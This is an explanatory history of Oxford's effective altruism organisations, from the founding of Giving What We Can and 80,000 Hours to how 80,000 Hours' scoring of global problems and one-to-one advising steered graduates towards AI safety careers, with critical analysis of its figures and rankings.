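# Oxford's effective altruism organisations and the route into British AI safety careers

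## Three organisations founded in Oxford, 2009 to 2012

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and try to act on them. It got its name in Oxford in 2011. Between 2009 and 2012, a small group of philosophers and students there set up Giving What We Can, which asks people to give away a tenth of their income; 80,000 Hours, which advises graduates on their careers; and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that housed the other two. The group first focused on global poverty. Within a few years, the career advice had begun to favour work on artificial intelligence, and it became one of the ways people in Britain entered AI safety.

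AI safety is work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Technical researchers try to make these systems do what their developers intend (the problem of "alignment"), test them for dangerous abilities and look for ways to monitor them. People on the policy side, often called "AI governance", work on the laws, standards and institutions that could keep companies and governments from building or using such systems recklessly. Technical work mostly calls for machine learning or mathematics, so graduates in politics, law or philosophy have a better chance in policy.

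### The pledge

In 2005 Toby Ord, an Australian graduate student in philosophy at Oxford, chose an essay question about whether people ought to give up a luxury whenever that would let them save a life. To answer it, he returned to the work of Peter Singer, the philosopher who in 1972 asked readers to imagine passing a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone thinks they should wade in, even if it ruins a good suit. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people with money to spare have the same duty to strangers dying of poverty abroad.

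Many people accept this argument without changing what they do. In *Why I give*, Michelle Hutchinson, who later ran Giving What We Can, remembers finding Singer compelling in philosophy class but letting the matter drop because nobody around her seemed to act on it. Ord, however, resolved to give away most of what he would earn and worked out what that would achieve.

According to Philanthropy Impact's *Academic leads 'giving revolution' by pledging £1m of future earnings to charity*, Ord expected to earn about £1.5 million over his career on an ordinary academic salary, and thought he could give away about £1 million of it if he went on living like a student. Saving a year of healthy life cost about £30,000 in Britain and £2 in the most efficient programmes in developing countries, so £1 million would buy some 33 years of healthy life at home or half a million abroad. The EA Forum's *History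 of effective altruism* gives another version of the sum, in which a charity could cure a person of blindness for around £24, so Ord's donations could cure about 42,000 people. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Oxford Academic Sticks With Student Lifestyle to Enable Giving* (2009), he decided to give a tenth of his salary, then $50,000, plus everything he earned above about $33,000.

The results depend almost entirely on the £2 and £24 figures, which come from the cheap end of a very wide range. Ord made the same point, arguing that if the best programmes do hundreds or thousands of times more good per pound than typical ones, a donor's choice of charity matters far more than whether they give 5% or 15%.

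Ord wanted an organisation for people who would make a similar commitment, and had been considering the idea since 2006. In the spring of 2009 he met William MacAskill (then William Crouch), another philosophy student, in the graveyard of MacAskill's college. At a conference in San Francisco in 2016, the two said they had planned to talk for an hour but talked for five, and that MacAskill dropped his other projects to help. The pledge they settled on was much less strict than Ord's own commitment. It asks members to give at least 10% of their income, for the rest of their lives, to whichever organisations they believe use it best.

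Giving What We Can dates its launch to November 2009, while the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* gives December. November seems likelier, because on 16 November the Chronicle was already relaying an Australian newspaper's story about Ord's pledge. The EA Forum's history counts Bernadette Young as a third founder. Twenty-three people had signed at the start. A year later, 64 members had pledged a total of $21 million, an average of about $330,000 each, nearly all of it from salaries they had yet to earn.

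### From charities to careers

Benjamin Todd, an Oxford undergraduate who had been campaigning on climate change, heard Ord give his standard talk and signed the pledge about a week later, becoming the first member from outside the founders' circle. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in 2022, Todd said the next step was obvious, because if some charities do a thousand times more good than others, presumably some careers do too. At a Giving What We Can committee meeting, he said he was thinking of giving a talk on which career does the most good. MacAskill was planning the same talk, so they wrote it together and gave it in February 2011.

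Perhaps 20 to 25 people came. By Todd's count, about six of them changed their careers completely, and two were working at 80,000 Hours when he told the story eleven years later. He was a founder recalling an audience that had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so his account is weak evidence of how the talk would have affected graduates in general. But the talk persuaded the people in the room that the idea was promising. One listener, Richard Batty, told MacAskill that he should start an organisation, and a handful of them spent the summer building what they called High Impact Careers. Todd took charge of it in the autumn.

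He hated the name, and its replacement came from the opening line of a philosophy paper MacAskill was writing, which put a working life at 70,000 hours. A poetry professor told Todd that 80,000 had the better rhythm, and that figure also fit a working life of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. MacAskill changed his paper to match, and the published version, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013), opens with the new figure.

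### Earning to give

The new organisation launched publicly with an argument for becoming a banker. MacAskill set out the case in *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), a post on the blog of the Uehiro Centre, Oxford's centre for practical ethics. He used the term "professional philanthropy" for taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The idea later became known as earning to give.

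MacAskill argued first that a banker could earn well over £6 million in a career, half of which would cover the wages of several charity workers. He then considered who would take each job if the graduate turned it down. The charity would hire somebody else who would do most of the same good, but the bank's replacement would probably keep the money, as 80,000 Hours pointed out in its launch notice (2011). On this reasoning, the donor has a much larger counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened anyway. Finally, MacAskill argued that a donor is more flexible, because money can be switched to a better cause when one turns up, while a charity worker's experience is hard to transfer to another cause.

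In the comments, a member of 80,000 Hours who signed as Ben gave figures for a more modest case. He wrote that he might earn £30,000 a year as an Oxfam fundraiser but would soon earn £100,000 as a management consultant. He could then live on the same £30,000 and spend the other £70,000 on hiring a far better fundraiser than himself.

MacAskill presented the argument on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme on 22 November 2011. The interviewer, John Humphrys, objected that on this logic everyone should go into banking and nobody would be left to do the charity work. 80,000 Hours, in *Today Show* (2011), rightly called this a misunderstanding, because the argument was about what one more graduate should do, given what everybody else is already doing.

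Readers of the blog post raised harder objections. One, posing as a professional hit man, argued that his trade paid better than banking, that someone else would do the killing if he declined, and that he too could fund the best causes. MacAskill answered with the doctrine of double effect, an ethical principle that permits causing harm as an unintended side effect of pursuing a much greater good, but not as a means to it. The hit man earns his fee by killing, whereas any harm a banker does is incidental to the job. The reader replied that a drunk driver does not intend harm either, and MacAskill said that a drunk driver is not pursuing any greater good. His reply answers the hit man, but only by adding a moral limit to the original argument, which ranked jobs purely by the good their earnings could buy.

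Other readers doubted the facts. One said that a gifted aid worker might make a poor banker, and another complained that finance was already drawing physicists away from fusion research. Members of 80,000 Hours replied that people with especially valuable skills should use them directly, and that the case for high earnings held only for typical charity workers and physicists. This was a large concession for an organisation recruiting at Oxford, where many students could reasonably consider themselves atypical.

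MacAskill also wrote in the post that each member could expect to save over 10,000 lives. For a banker giving away half of £6 million, that means one life for every £300. According to the University of Oxford's later notice, which uses estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell, $8.6 million of members' gifts to the Against Malaria Foundation saved about 2,000 lives, or one for every $4,300. At that price, the banker would save something like a thousand people, about a tenth of MacAskill's figure.

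The campaign worked very well as publicity. The group copied what Giving What We Can had done two years earlier, with help from the university's press office, and wrote its website overnight before the broadcast. Todd came to think the coverage had been a mistake. His half of the February talk had covered careers that might do even more good than earning to give, such as research, government policy and advocacy, but he says nobody remembered it. Until about 2015 or 2016, the public knew 80,000 Hours mainly for telling graduates to become bankers.

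### One charity for both

By the summer of 2011 volunteers were running two growing organisations and wanted to hire staff. Hutchinson writes that they decided to register both as a single body, for flexibility and efficiency, and that she had to find out how to set up a company, become a charity and employ people.

MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, records that seventeen people, including Ord, Todd, Hutchinson and Batty, voted on a name for the new body on 3 December 2011. They chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". The founders expected it to be a legal shell with little public presence, and Ord has said they were unsure whether anyone would use the name much. Jeff Kaufman, in *A Name for a Movement?*, found "effective altruist" in a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, but the movement adopted the phrase only after the Oxford vote.

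Nobody wrote a definition of effective altruism at the time. MacAskill later defined it as working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. "Good" here means people's wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally, though he treats that as a working assumption. The definition doesn't include a duty to make sacrifices, which 80% of respondents to a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders wanted left out. It also doesn't tie anyone to a particular cause, so a person could move from malaria nets to AI and still accept all of it.

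The charity's formal purposes were closer to the group's original interests. The company dates from 23 February 2012, and the Charity Commission's *Governance* page for the charity, which now has the name Effective Ventures Foundation, shows its registration on 20 November 2012. The Charity Commission's *Governing document* entry sets out three particular objects:

- making charities more efficient and effective, by informing and advising the people who work for them or are otherwise concerned with them;
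- advancing education by providing information about the ethics of career choices;
- preventing or relieving poverty, through research into its causes and the best ways to reduce it.

The first fits Giving What We Can and the second fits 80,000 Hours. AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects) are not mentioned, but a general clause lets the trustees pursue any purpose that is charitable in English law. This wording includes amendments from 2022 and 2023, so the 2012 text may have differed. The umbrella organisation broke up after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

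The charity's first five employees started in July 2012. Their first office was a strip of balcony, about four metres by ten, above a medieval hall at Exeter College. A later one was a back room behind an estate agent's, and an early donor who visited asked whether it was legal. Todd, one of the five, had also considered a doctorate in climate economics and a career in investing, while his friend Matt was choosing between the charity and the trading firm Jane Street. They saw that Matt would earn more in finance and that Todd was better suited to running an organisation. So Matt went to Jane Street, and his donations paid for several of the charity's staff.

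### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford already had a research group working on threats to human survival, the Future of Humanity Institute, which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes its early work on dangers such as nuclear war, asteroid impacts and advanced nanotechnology, and a workshop that brought in Yudkowsky. Ord was the main link between the institute and the new organisations. When he launched Giving What We Can, he was a research fellow in the Oxford Martin School, a university research school that included Bostrom's institute, and by 2022 he was a senior research fellow at the institute. He was already worried about existential risk in 2009 and told MacAskill so in the graveyard; "at the time I thought he was literally insane", MacAskill recalled. KindLink's undated listing, *Centre for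 Effective Altruism*, puts the charity in Suite 2 of Littlegate House, the building where the institute worked, but its income figure of more than £15 million means it must date from well after 2012. When the institute closed in April 2024, its final statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, named effective altruism, AI alignment and AI governance among the ideas it had helped to germinate. That seems to overstate the institute's role in effective altruism's first years, since Ord and MacAskill both trace their start to Singer and world poverty. Its influence on the group is easier to document from 2014, when, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history*, the centre and the institute jointly set up the Global Priorities Project.

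## How the advice moved from giving money to working on AI, 2012 to 2016

From about 2015, according to the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours played down earning to give in favour of direct work, especially in research, advocacy and policy. By the end of 2016 it ranked AI above every other problem it had scored, and it wanted suitable graduates to work on AI themselves. The change rested on two separate arguments, one about which problems matter most and the other about whether those problems were short of money or of people.

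### From global health to future generations

Todd explains in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that 80,000 Hours began with global health and moved on by looking for problems that were big, solvable and neglected. An early 80,000 Hours ranking, *Which cause is most effective*, is undated but seems to be from 2013 or 2014. Staff scored eleven causes from 1 to 5 for importance, tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and uncrowdedness (how little effort the cause already attracted). Research into priorities and the promotion of effective altruism came top, each scoring 5, 4 and 5. Global catastrophic risks came third with 4, 2 and 5, and global health sixth with 2, 5 and 3.

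AI appeared under catastrophic risks, next to synthetic biology, rather than as a cause of its own. The staff called the idea that it might one day prove very dangerous "an unusual view we take seriously". They marked the whole category down for tractability because nobody knew which projects would help, and research on a dangerous technology might even speed up its development. They marked global health down for importance because, although they were confident that bed nets helped people now, they knew very little about whether better health was a promising way to improve the distant future.

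*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* later retraced the argument that led 80,000 Hours' staff to give the distant future so much weight. Members of Giving What We Can already accepted that a stranger's location makes no moral difference. The staff extended their concern to farmed animals, which number around a trillion a year by their count and receive a thousandth of the funding that global health does, and then to people not yet born. The future could hold far more people than are alive today. Governments and markets neglect future people because they can't vote or buy anything, and a catastrophe that ended humanity would prevent all of them from existing.

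On this view, even a small cut in the risk of extinction could do more good than curing a disease. The conclusion depends on judging actions by expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a 10% chance of helping ten people is as good as certainly helping one. People in the movement came to use the word "longtermism" for the broader view that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important moral aims.

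The staff still had to choose among the risks. Climate change got the most attention, but they thought it unlikely to end civilisation. AI got hardly any attention. Robert Wiblin, who worked on research and outreach at 80,000 Hours, estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on AI safety, and that spending on it had been $3 million in 2015 and would reach $9 million in 2017. Companies and governments were spending over a hundred times as much to make AI more powerful.

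### Putting numbers on it

In April 2016, by the EA Forum's dating, Wiblin published a numerical method for comparing problems. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, had devised the basic framework, and staff of the Future of Humanity Institute helped 80,000 Hours to develop it. As 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets it out, the good that one more person does by working on a problem is the product of three factors:

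- scale, or how much better the world would be if somebody solved the whole problem;
- solvability, or the share of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the effort going into it;
- neglectedness, or how much one more person adds to the existing effort. A newcomer adds 10% to a field of ten people and 0.01% to a field of ten thousand.

A problem can score up to 16 points for scale, 12 for neglectedness and 8 for solvability. The scores are logarithmic, so two extra points mean ten times as much, and users add the three scores instead of multiplying them. 80,000 Hours scored solvability by a looser, qualitative test until a revision in early 2017 gave it an exact definition.

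Wiblin's profile of AI risk, in the version that circulated in 2017, gave it 15 for scale, based on an estimated 1% to 10% chance of a serious catastrophe within a century. AI risk scored 8 for neglectedness because annual funding was about $10 million, and 4 for solvability because he thought doubling the effort would remove about 1% of the risk. Under the same rules, easily preventable disease in poor countries would score about 13 for scale, since it causes the loss of some 200 to 500 million years of healthy life annually. Annual spending is about $300 billion, too much for even the lowest neglectedness score. If doubling that spending would solve between a tenth and all of the problem, the solvability score would be 6 to 8.

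| | AI risk | Health in poor countries | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 | about 13 | 2 |
| Neglectedness | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Solvability | 4 | 6 to 8 | −2 to −4 |
| Total | 27 | 19 to 21 | 6 to 8 |

A lead of six to eight points means an extra person working on AI is 1,000 to 10,000 times as useful as one working in the lower-scoring area. That fits the published 2016 result, in which AI came first of ten areas and health in the developing world came last, more than a thousandfold behind, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*.

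Neglectedness accounts for most of the lead. On the old scale of 1 to 5, catastrophic risks had scored only two points higher than global health for uncrowdedness and three points lower for tractability. The new logarithmic scores could give a tiny field a much larger advantage. They also made the definition of each problem more important, and 80,000 Hours warned that narrowly defined problems tend to score higher than broad ones. Here it was comparing a very narrow problem, AI safety, with a very broad one, global health. The $10 million also excluded AI companies' ordinary work to make their products reliable, because the staff counted only effort aimed directly at the problem. The solvability score was supposed to correct for that, but it was the hardest of the three to estimate.

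Future generations are included in the scale score, where cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point counts the same as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. About 7.4 billion people were alive in 2016, so a one-point cut would save 74 million of them in expectation, or roughly 3 billion years of life if each had 40 years left. Spread over a century, that is 30 million years of life annually, about a thirtieth of the billion used in the scoring. Someone who cared only about people alive today would therefore take about three points off AI's score. AI would still lead health by three to five points, and 80,000 Hours considered a gap of three or less a close call.

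Future people matter more in the comparison between AI and factory farming. When a reader asked about the rankings in OmariZi's *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, Todd replied that the two had similar scores for neglectedness and solvability. He put the scale of AI 100 to 1,000 times higher, mainly because of existential risk and other very long-term effects. This gives AI a lead of four to six points, at least half of which would disappear if future people were left out.

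The method also added up to four points for personal fit, so it did not imply that everybody should work on AI. Four points represented a hundredfold difference between somebody who could lead a field and somebody with no relevant skills. For a gifted epidemiologist with no aptitude for computing, personal fit could therefore offset much of AI's lead over health.

### People instead of money

A graduate who accepted the ranking could still have gone into banking and funded AI safety research. In November 2015, Todd argued against this in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. He thought many of the best causes had donors waiting and too few people able to do the work. The staff had made a similar point in the earlier ranking of causes, saying that malaria nets suit donors because they need money and very little extra skilled labour.

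In AI safety, by contrast, Wiblin described a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), Elon Musk had given $10 million for grants to researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group working on the mathematics of safe AI, each ran on about $1 million a year. Musk's gift could have covered both budgets for about five years.

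This undercut the 2011 case for banking, which assumed that charities could easily replace a graduate who turned them down. Where a field has nobody else to hire, a graduate who does the work makes more difference than a banker whose donations add to money the field can't readily spend. The argument didn't apply to every cause, since charities campaigning against factory farming had plenty of enthusiastic volunteers but too little money to employ them.

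Vipul Naik offered a simpler explanation, cited in Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints*, that the organisations might not have been paying enough. If so, donors could fund higher salaries to attract the missing talent, and earning to give would still be useful. 80,000 Hours' budget gives this explanation some support, because at the end of 2016 the organisation wanted to raise salaries by about 30%, partly to attract better staff. The explanation seems weaker for technical AI safety, where higher pay couldn't quickly produce researchers with the right training.

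Some readers took "talent gap" to mean that any able person would be useful. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2018 that it was partly to blame for the confusion, and that problem areas lack people with specific skills.

### The career review and the 46 candidates

In 2015 the staff of 80,000 Hours decided that technical AI safety was one of the movement's most pressing talent gaps. They published a full career review and, that December, a summary called *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks*. The summary opened by inviting anyone who wanted to enter the field to fill in a form, and referred readers to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the reasons to worry. Wiblin's profile suggested that a good candidate would be capable of a doctorate at one of the top 20 programmes in computer science or a similar quantitative subject, though they didn't need to have done one.

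In its annual review a year later, 80,000 Hours (2016) reported that the career review had drawn over 8,000 views and that it had identified 46 candidates. Each had studied a relevant technical subject, worried about existential risks, wanted to enter the field and had changed plans because of 80,000 Hours. The staff found them a mentor who was a machine learning researcher connected with the Future of Humanity Institute. One candidate had since joined a leading company working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people do, and another had joined Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

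The 46 people wanted to work on AI safety, and many were still students. Their number is large compared with the world total of fewer than 100, but the review names only those two new jobs.

The same review has a better measure of what the advice had achieved by then. 80,000 Hours counted "plan changes", cases in which people reported having switched career plans because of its advice and expected to do more good as a result. Staff rated each one 0.1, 1 or 10 for the additional good they expected. Across 2015 and 2016 they gave 32 people a 10:

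| New path | People |
|---|---|
| Job at an effective altruism organisation | 16 |
| Earning to give, over $100,000 a year | 5 |
| Wealthy donor to top causes | 3 |
| Running an effective altruism student group | 3 |
| AI safety research | 2 |
| Building up the AI safety field | 1 |
| Graduate study in machine learning | 1 |
| Business serving the global poor | 1 |

Only four of the 32 concerned AI, while eight involved plans to give large sums of money and 16 involved work for the movement itself. Some of those movement jobs may have helped AI safety indirectly, but the table doesn't show how many.

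In a random sample of 30 people rated 1, the largest group, seven people, had taken the Giving What We Can pledge. Two planned doctorates in economics or machine learning, and none named AI safety as their path. Five were heading for policy work on the top problem areas, which may have included AI.

80,000 Hours recorded 1,400 plan changes in 2016, worth over 900 after weighting, nearly three times the 2015 figure. The cost of each weighted change fell from £691 to £250. The staff acknowledged that some of the growth came from surveying more users, and they were uneasy that the number of the most valuable changes had grown by only about 50% while the number of middling ones had grown by 360%. They attributed the difference to the several years a major career change takes, and expected perhaps a tenth of the middling cases to become valuable ones.

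Donations were still the easiest result to value in money. 80,000 Hours wrote that it aimed to fill talent gaps, but its clearest justification for its £250,000 budget was that it had led 115 people to take the Giving What We Can pledge. Giving What We Can valued their future donations at about £5 million. 80,000 Hours also counted three people who each intended to give away more than $100 million.

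### Objections and replies

The probabilities were the easiest part of the AI argument to attack. Wiblin cited a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists. Only 29 answered, and more than half of them thought machines would probably be able to do most human jobs by 2050. A forecast of when such machines will arrive is also not evidence that they will be dangerous. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning academic, doubted that anyone could make useful predictions so far ahead. The economist Robin Hanson expected machines to overtake people too gradually for any one machine to gain much power.

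Wiblin answered that people don't need to be certain of a fire to buy insurance. To those who thought it was too early to start, he replied that there was perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. He added that the solution might need a series of insights, which researchers couldn't rush at the end.

The insurance reply is a good answer to people who want proof before they act. It helps less in choosing between AI and malaria, where the size of the estimate matters, and no data ruled out lower guesses. If the staff had put the risk at 0.1% instead of about 3%, and assumed that doubling the effort would remove a thousandth of it instead of a hundredth, AI would have scored five points lower and its lead over health would have shrunk to between one and three points.

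80,000 Hours accepted much of this. It told readers to take the totals with "a lot of salt", said it didn't believe any problem was really 10,000 times more pressing than another, and used other evidence alongside the scores. Hilton later changed the inputs when he rewrote the profile as *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, putting the risk at about 10% and spending in 2020 at about $50 million. Those two revisions almost cancel out under the 2017 rules.

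The ranking also depended on ethical assumptions, which the staff acknowledged from the start. The early list came with alternative versions for readers who disagreed. The version for readers who gave future people less weight began with promoting effective altruism, followed by factory farming and global health, and dropped catastrophic risks from the top five. The version for those who trusted common sense more put global health first. In 2016 readers could take a quiz that reordered the problems to match their own values. Graduates who didn't take it got the default list, which reflected the staff's values as well as their research and had AI at the top. Sadoff, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, a 2020 student essay, still objected that the ranking put a hypothetical disaster ahead of suffering that was happening now and could be relieved.

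The objection that a small circle had persuaded itself is harder to dismiss. Wiblin named six people he had spoken to for the AI profile: Bostrom, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Jan Leike of DeepMind, Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Daniel Dewey, who looked for researchers and projects to fund. All six worked on AI risk or funded that work. Wiblin also spoke to an unnamed computer science professor and several other researchers, and he linked to critics.

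80,000 Hours had admitted a similar conflict of interest in its early list. The list put research into priorities and the promotion of effective altruism first, and its parent charity did both. The staff replied that they had chosen this work because they thought it the most valuable, so it was no surprise that they ranked it highly. That explains the overlap but doesn't make the ranking independent. The table of 32 plan changes doesn't make it independent either, since the organisation gave its highest mark to people who went to work for the movement itself.

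Early judgements also tended to last. In *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a staff member later explained that one person made the ranking by combining the opinions of colleagues and advisers, starting from the previous lists.

Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, responded to the 80,000 Hours table around 2017 with a different ranking in *Best problems to work on*. Among threats to humanity's survival, he put AI third, after nuclear war and biotechnology, though he thought it might come first for a research group like his own.

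### Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism

Giving What We Can continued to focus on the pledge. Its £5 million estimate for the 115 new members assumed that they would give to its recommended charities, and its research was still comparing causes such as global health and climate change, and favoured health. 80,000 Hours thought the difference between the two organisations mattered. It judged that one recruit to AI safety might well have stayed with international development if Giving What We Can had been the only one of the two.

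The Centre for Effective Altruism, still the legal home of both organisations, supported the wider movement, so 80,000 Hours sent its readers to existing groups and conferences instead of building its own community. About 43% of the people who changed plans in 2016, or some 600, said they wanted to become more involved in the movement. The centre's research division, whose head cared most about the long-run future, was advising several billionaires on where to give.

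Its Global Priorities Project helped 80,000 Hours publish the scoring method that ranked AI first, and also made recommendations on British overseas aid. In December 2015 the government redirected £2.5 billion of aid spending along the lines the project had proposed, though 80,000 Hours didn't know how far the project was responsible.

By the end of 2016, 80,000 Hours had also moved its base to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it planned to bring all its full-time staff together, but it continued to recruit at British universities.

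The movement's members changed their minds more slowly than its career advisers. Moss and Schmiess's *EA Survey 2020* found that global poverty was still the highest-rated cause, although its rating had fallen steadily since 2015 while that of AI risk had risen. The most involved members were the keenest on long-term causes. In the 2019 survey, 57% of those who had switched causes had switched from global poverty, mostly towards the long-term future. But people who had become less involved often cited disagreement over causes, so part of the trend may also come from supporters of poverty relief drifting away.

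## How 80,000 Hours moved individuals into AI safety, 2016 to 2020

The main in-person service of 80,000 Hours in 2016 was a four-hour workshop. The organisation ran 48 workshops and similar events that year, mostly at leading universities such as Oxford and Harvard, and more than 2,000 people came. About one in ten soon reported changing their career plans, though usually only modestly. The staff had come to think that a few large changes were worth more than many small ones. In February 2017 they stopped giving workshops and assigned Peter McIntyre and Brenton Mayer to one-to-one advice.

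The website's page on AI had helped persuade them. About 3,000 people a month read it, and it ended with an offer of help to anyone who wanted to work in AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017*, that offer brought in one or two excellent candidates each month. The staff rated an hour spent advising people like these as doing more good than an hour spent on workshops.

### From an article to an introduction

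By about June 2017 the staff had settled on a routine:

1. They drew up a list of "priority paths", jobs they thought unusually valuable and that graduates seldom considered. The first explicit list dates from 2017. It drew on a survey of the movement's leaders and on the staff's view of what the top problems lacked, and it included AI policy and strategy as well as technical research.
2. They published articles and podcast interviews on why each path mattered, who would suit it and how to get in.
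3. Most of these ended with an invitation to apply for advice.
4. Advisers picked out roughly the top fifth of applicants. A typical choice, as 80,000 Hours (2019) described one, had studied computer science at one of the world's top 20 universities, had read about AI safety on the website and wanted help getting into a relevant graduate programme.
5. The applicant wrote out their plans and questions, then spoke to an adviser on Skype for 30 to 60 minutes, first to narrow down the options and then to agree on what to do next.
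6. The adviser introduced them to researchers, employers or sources of funding. People interested in technical AI safety might meet David Krueger, a doctoral student in Montreal who had been an intern at the Future of Humanity Institute.
7. Advisers kept in touch with some people by email. In *How do you decide who to advise?*, a question session from 2019, the head of advising explained that staff also went back each year to people who had made large changes, to see how those had turned out.

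Most of these steps resembled the work of a university careers service, but 80,000 Hours had decided in advance which jobs mattered most and gave its time to the applicants with the best chance of getting them.

### One month in 2017

The staff published figures for September 2017, which they considered a typical month:

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Visited the website | 162,640 | |
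| Spent five minutes or more on a problem profile or career review | 3,042 | 2% |
| Applied for advice | 225 | 7% |
| Made the top group of applicants | 43 | 19% |
| Received advice | 41 | 95% |
| Expected to make a change rated 10 within 18 months | about 8 | 20% |

80,000 Hours spent $65,000 that month, or about $8,100 for each of the eight people whose changes were rated 10, the top mark until then.

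The staff thought this figure was too high in one respect, because much of the money went on research, training and articles that would bring in more people later. It also left out the good they could have done in other jobs, and adding an estimate of that raised the cost to $42,000. The estimate relied on what the movement's organisations said their own employees were worth, and a year later 80,000 Hours decided such figures weren't reliable enough to report.

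The table also overstates the website's role. Of the 274 top applicants recorded in the 2017 review, 132 had responded to an appeal online, but 62 had come through EA Global, the movement's own conferences. The last row is a forecast. About 10% of the people advised had been making a change rated 10 within six months, and staff guessed that the proportion would double over the following year.

### What the ratings meant

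Staff rated each plan change by how valuable the new career was compared with the old one, and by how likely the person was to have switched anyway. At the end of 2017 they decided that the top rating covered cases of very different value, so they added ratings of 100 and 1,000. In 2018 they dropped the lowest rating, 0.1, because those small shifts made up so little of the total.

In an appendix to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours gave examples of each rating:

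| Rating | Typical case | Recorded by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taking the Giving What We Can pledge | 1,986 |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety, or a junior job at an effective altruism charity | 133 |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute or OpenAI, or a manager at an effective altruism charity | 20 |
| 1,000 | Similar to a 100, but about ten times as valuable | 1 |

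Someone whose rating rose over time appears in more than one row. The staff added up the ratings as points, and the 21 cases in the bottom two rows accounted for about 3,000 of the 6,000 points 80,000 Hours had recorded since 2013.

The imbalance was greater when measured in money. In late 2017 the staff valued each career change by estimating how much in extra donations to the movement's funds would have done as much good. The total came to $55.8 million for about 3,200 people. One person accounted for $20 million and the next nine for $15.2 million, so ten careers made up 63% of the value. The staff's range for the first person was $700,000 to $60 million. Less than a third of the ten people's estimated value had materialised by then, and the rest depended on what they would do later.

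80,000 Hours kept most of the details confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of that $35 million came from work on AI. Its staff said their examples included global poverty and animal welfare.

The appendix also has figures for checking the forecast for September 2017. Between June and December 2017, advisers spent 889 hours on 278 people, or about three hours each. By the end of 2018 those people had earned 646 points. Four were rated 100, which leaves 246 points, enough for at most about 24 people rated 10. So after 12 to 18 months, around 10% of the group had made a change rated 10 or higher, half of what the staff had forecast. At that rate, each such change cost about $16,000.

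Stricter marking in 2018 may explain part of the shortfall, as staff thought it had cut the number of ratings of 10 by about 20%. The group still averaged 2.3 points per person, against a forecast of about 2, but the average would have been 0.9 without the four people rated 100.

### Students heading for AI safety

Technical AI safety was the largest area among the big career changes that 80,000 Hours recorded in 2017. Its staff said that by the end of the year, more than 15 people were at graduate school and aiming for AI safety research because of 80,000 Hours. Some were in well-known groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. One had published a paper on AI safety, and three others were writing papers.

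More than half of the people who switched to technical AI safety were in their early to mid-twenties, had a quantitative degree, and had heard of effective altruism without becoming active in it. This group found that 80,000 Hours' articles gave clearer next steps than anything else they had read, and applied for advice.

Fifteen students was a lot for a field in which Wiblin had recently counted fewer than 100 people worldwide. But the staff estimated that 40% of the people who made the 50 changes rated 10 that year had begun to have an impact, compared with 72% in 2016, because so many of them had years of study ahead.

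80,000 Hours then raised its bar for candidates. Wiblin's profile had suggested that they should be capable of a doctorate at a top-20 programme. In early 2018 some senior people in AI safety told 80,000 Hours that the top three would be a better test. It settled on the top ten but said it was still unsure. Some people were therefore following advice from 2017 that it might no longer have given them. The staff didn't tell them to stop, partly because a degree in machine learning would also be useful in engineering or AI policy. Fewer people switched to technical research in 2018, which the staff attributed to the higher bar.

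### Careers that led to London and Oxford

Nick Robinson studied philosophy at Cambridge. He came across Giving What We Can as an undergraduate and interned there, and the people he met around the Oxford organisations shifted his interest from international development to the distant future. He worried about AI but didn't see what a philosophy graduate could do about it. Then he read 80,000 Hours' career review of data science and taught himself the subject from online courses. He got a job at ASI Data Science, a London company run by members of the movement, after an 80,000 Hours staff member put him in touch with a former Centre for Effective Altruism employee who worked there.

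By late 2016 Robinson was helping ASI build a scheme to train AI safety researchers. He thought that without 80,000 Hours and the people around it he would probably have become a teacher or joined a development charity, and given away 10% of his income. The staff were most confident that he would otherwise have been very unlikely to go into data science.

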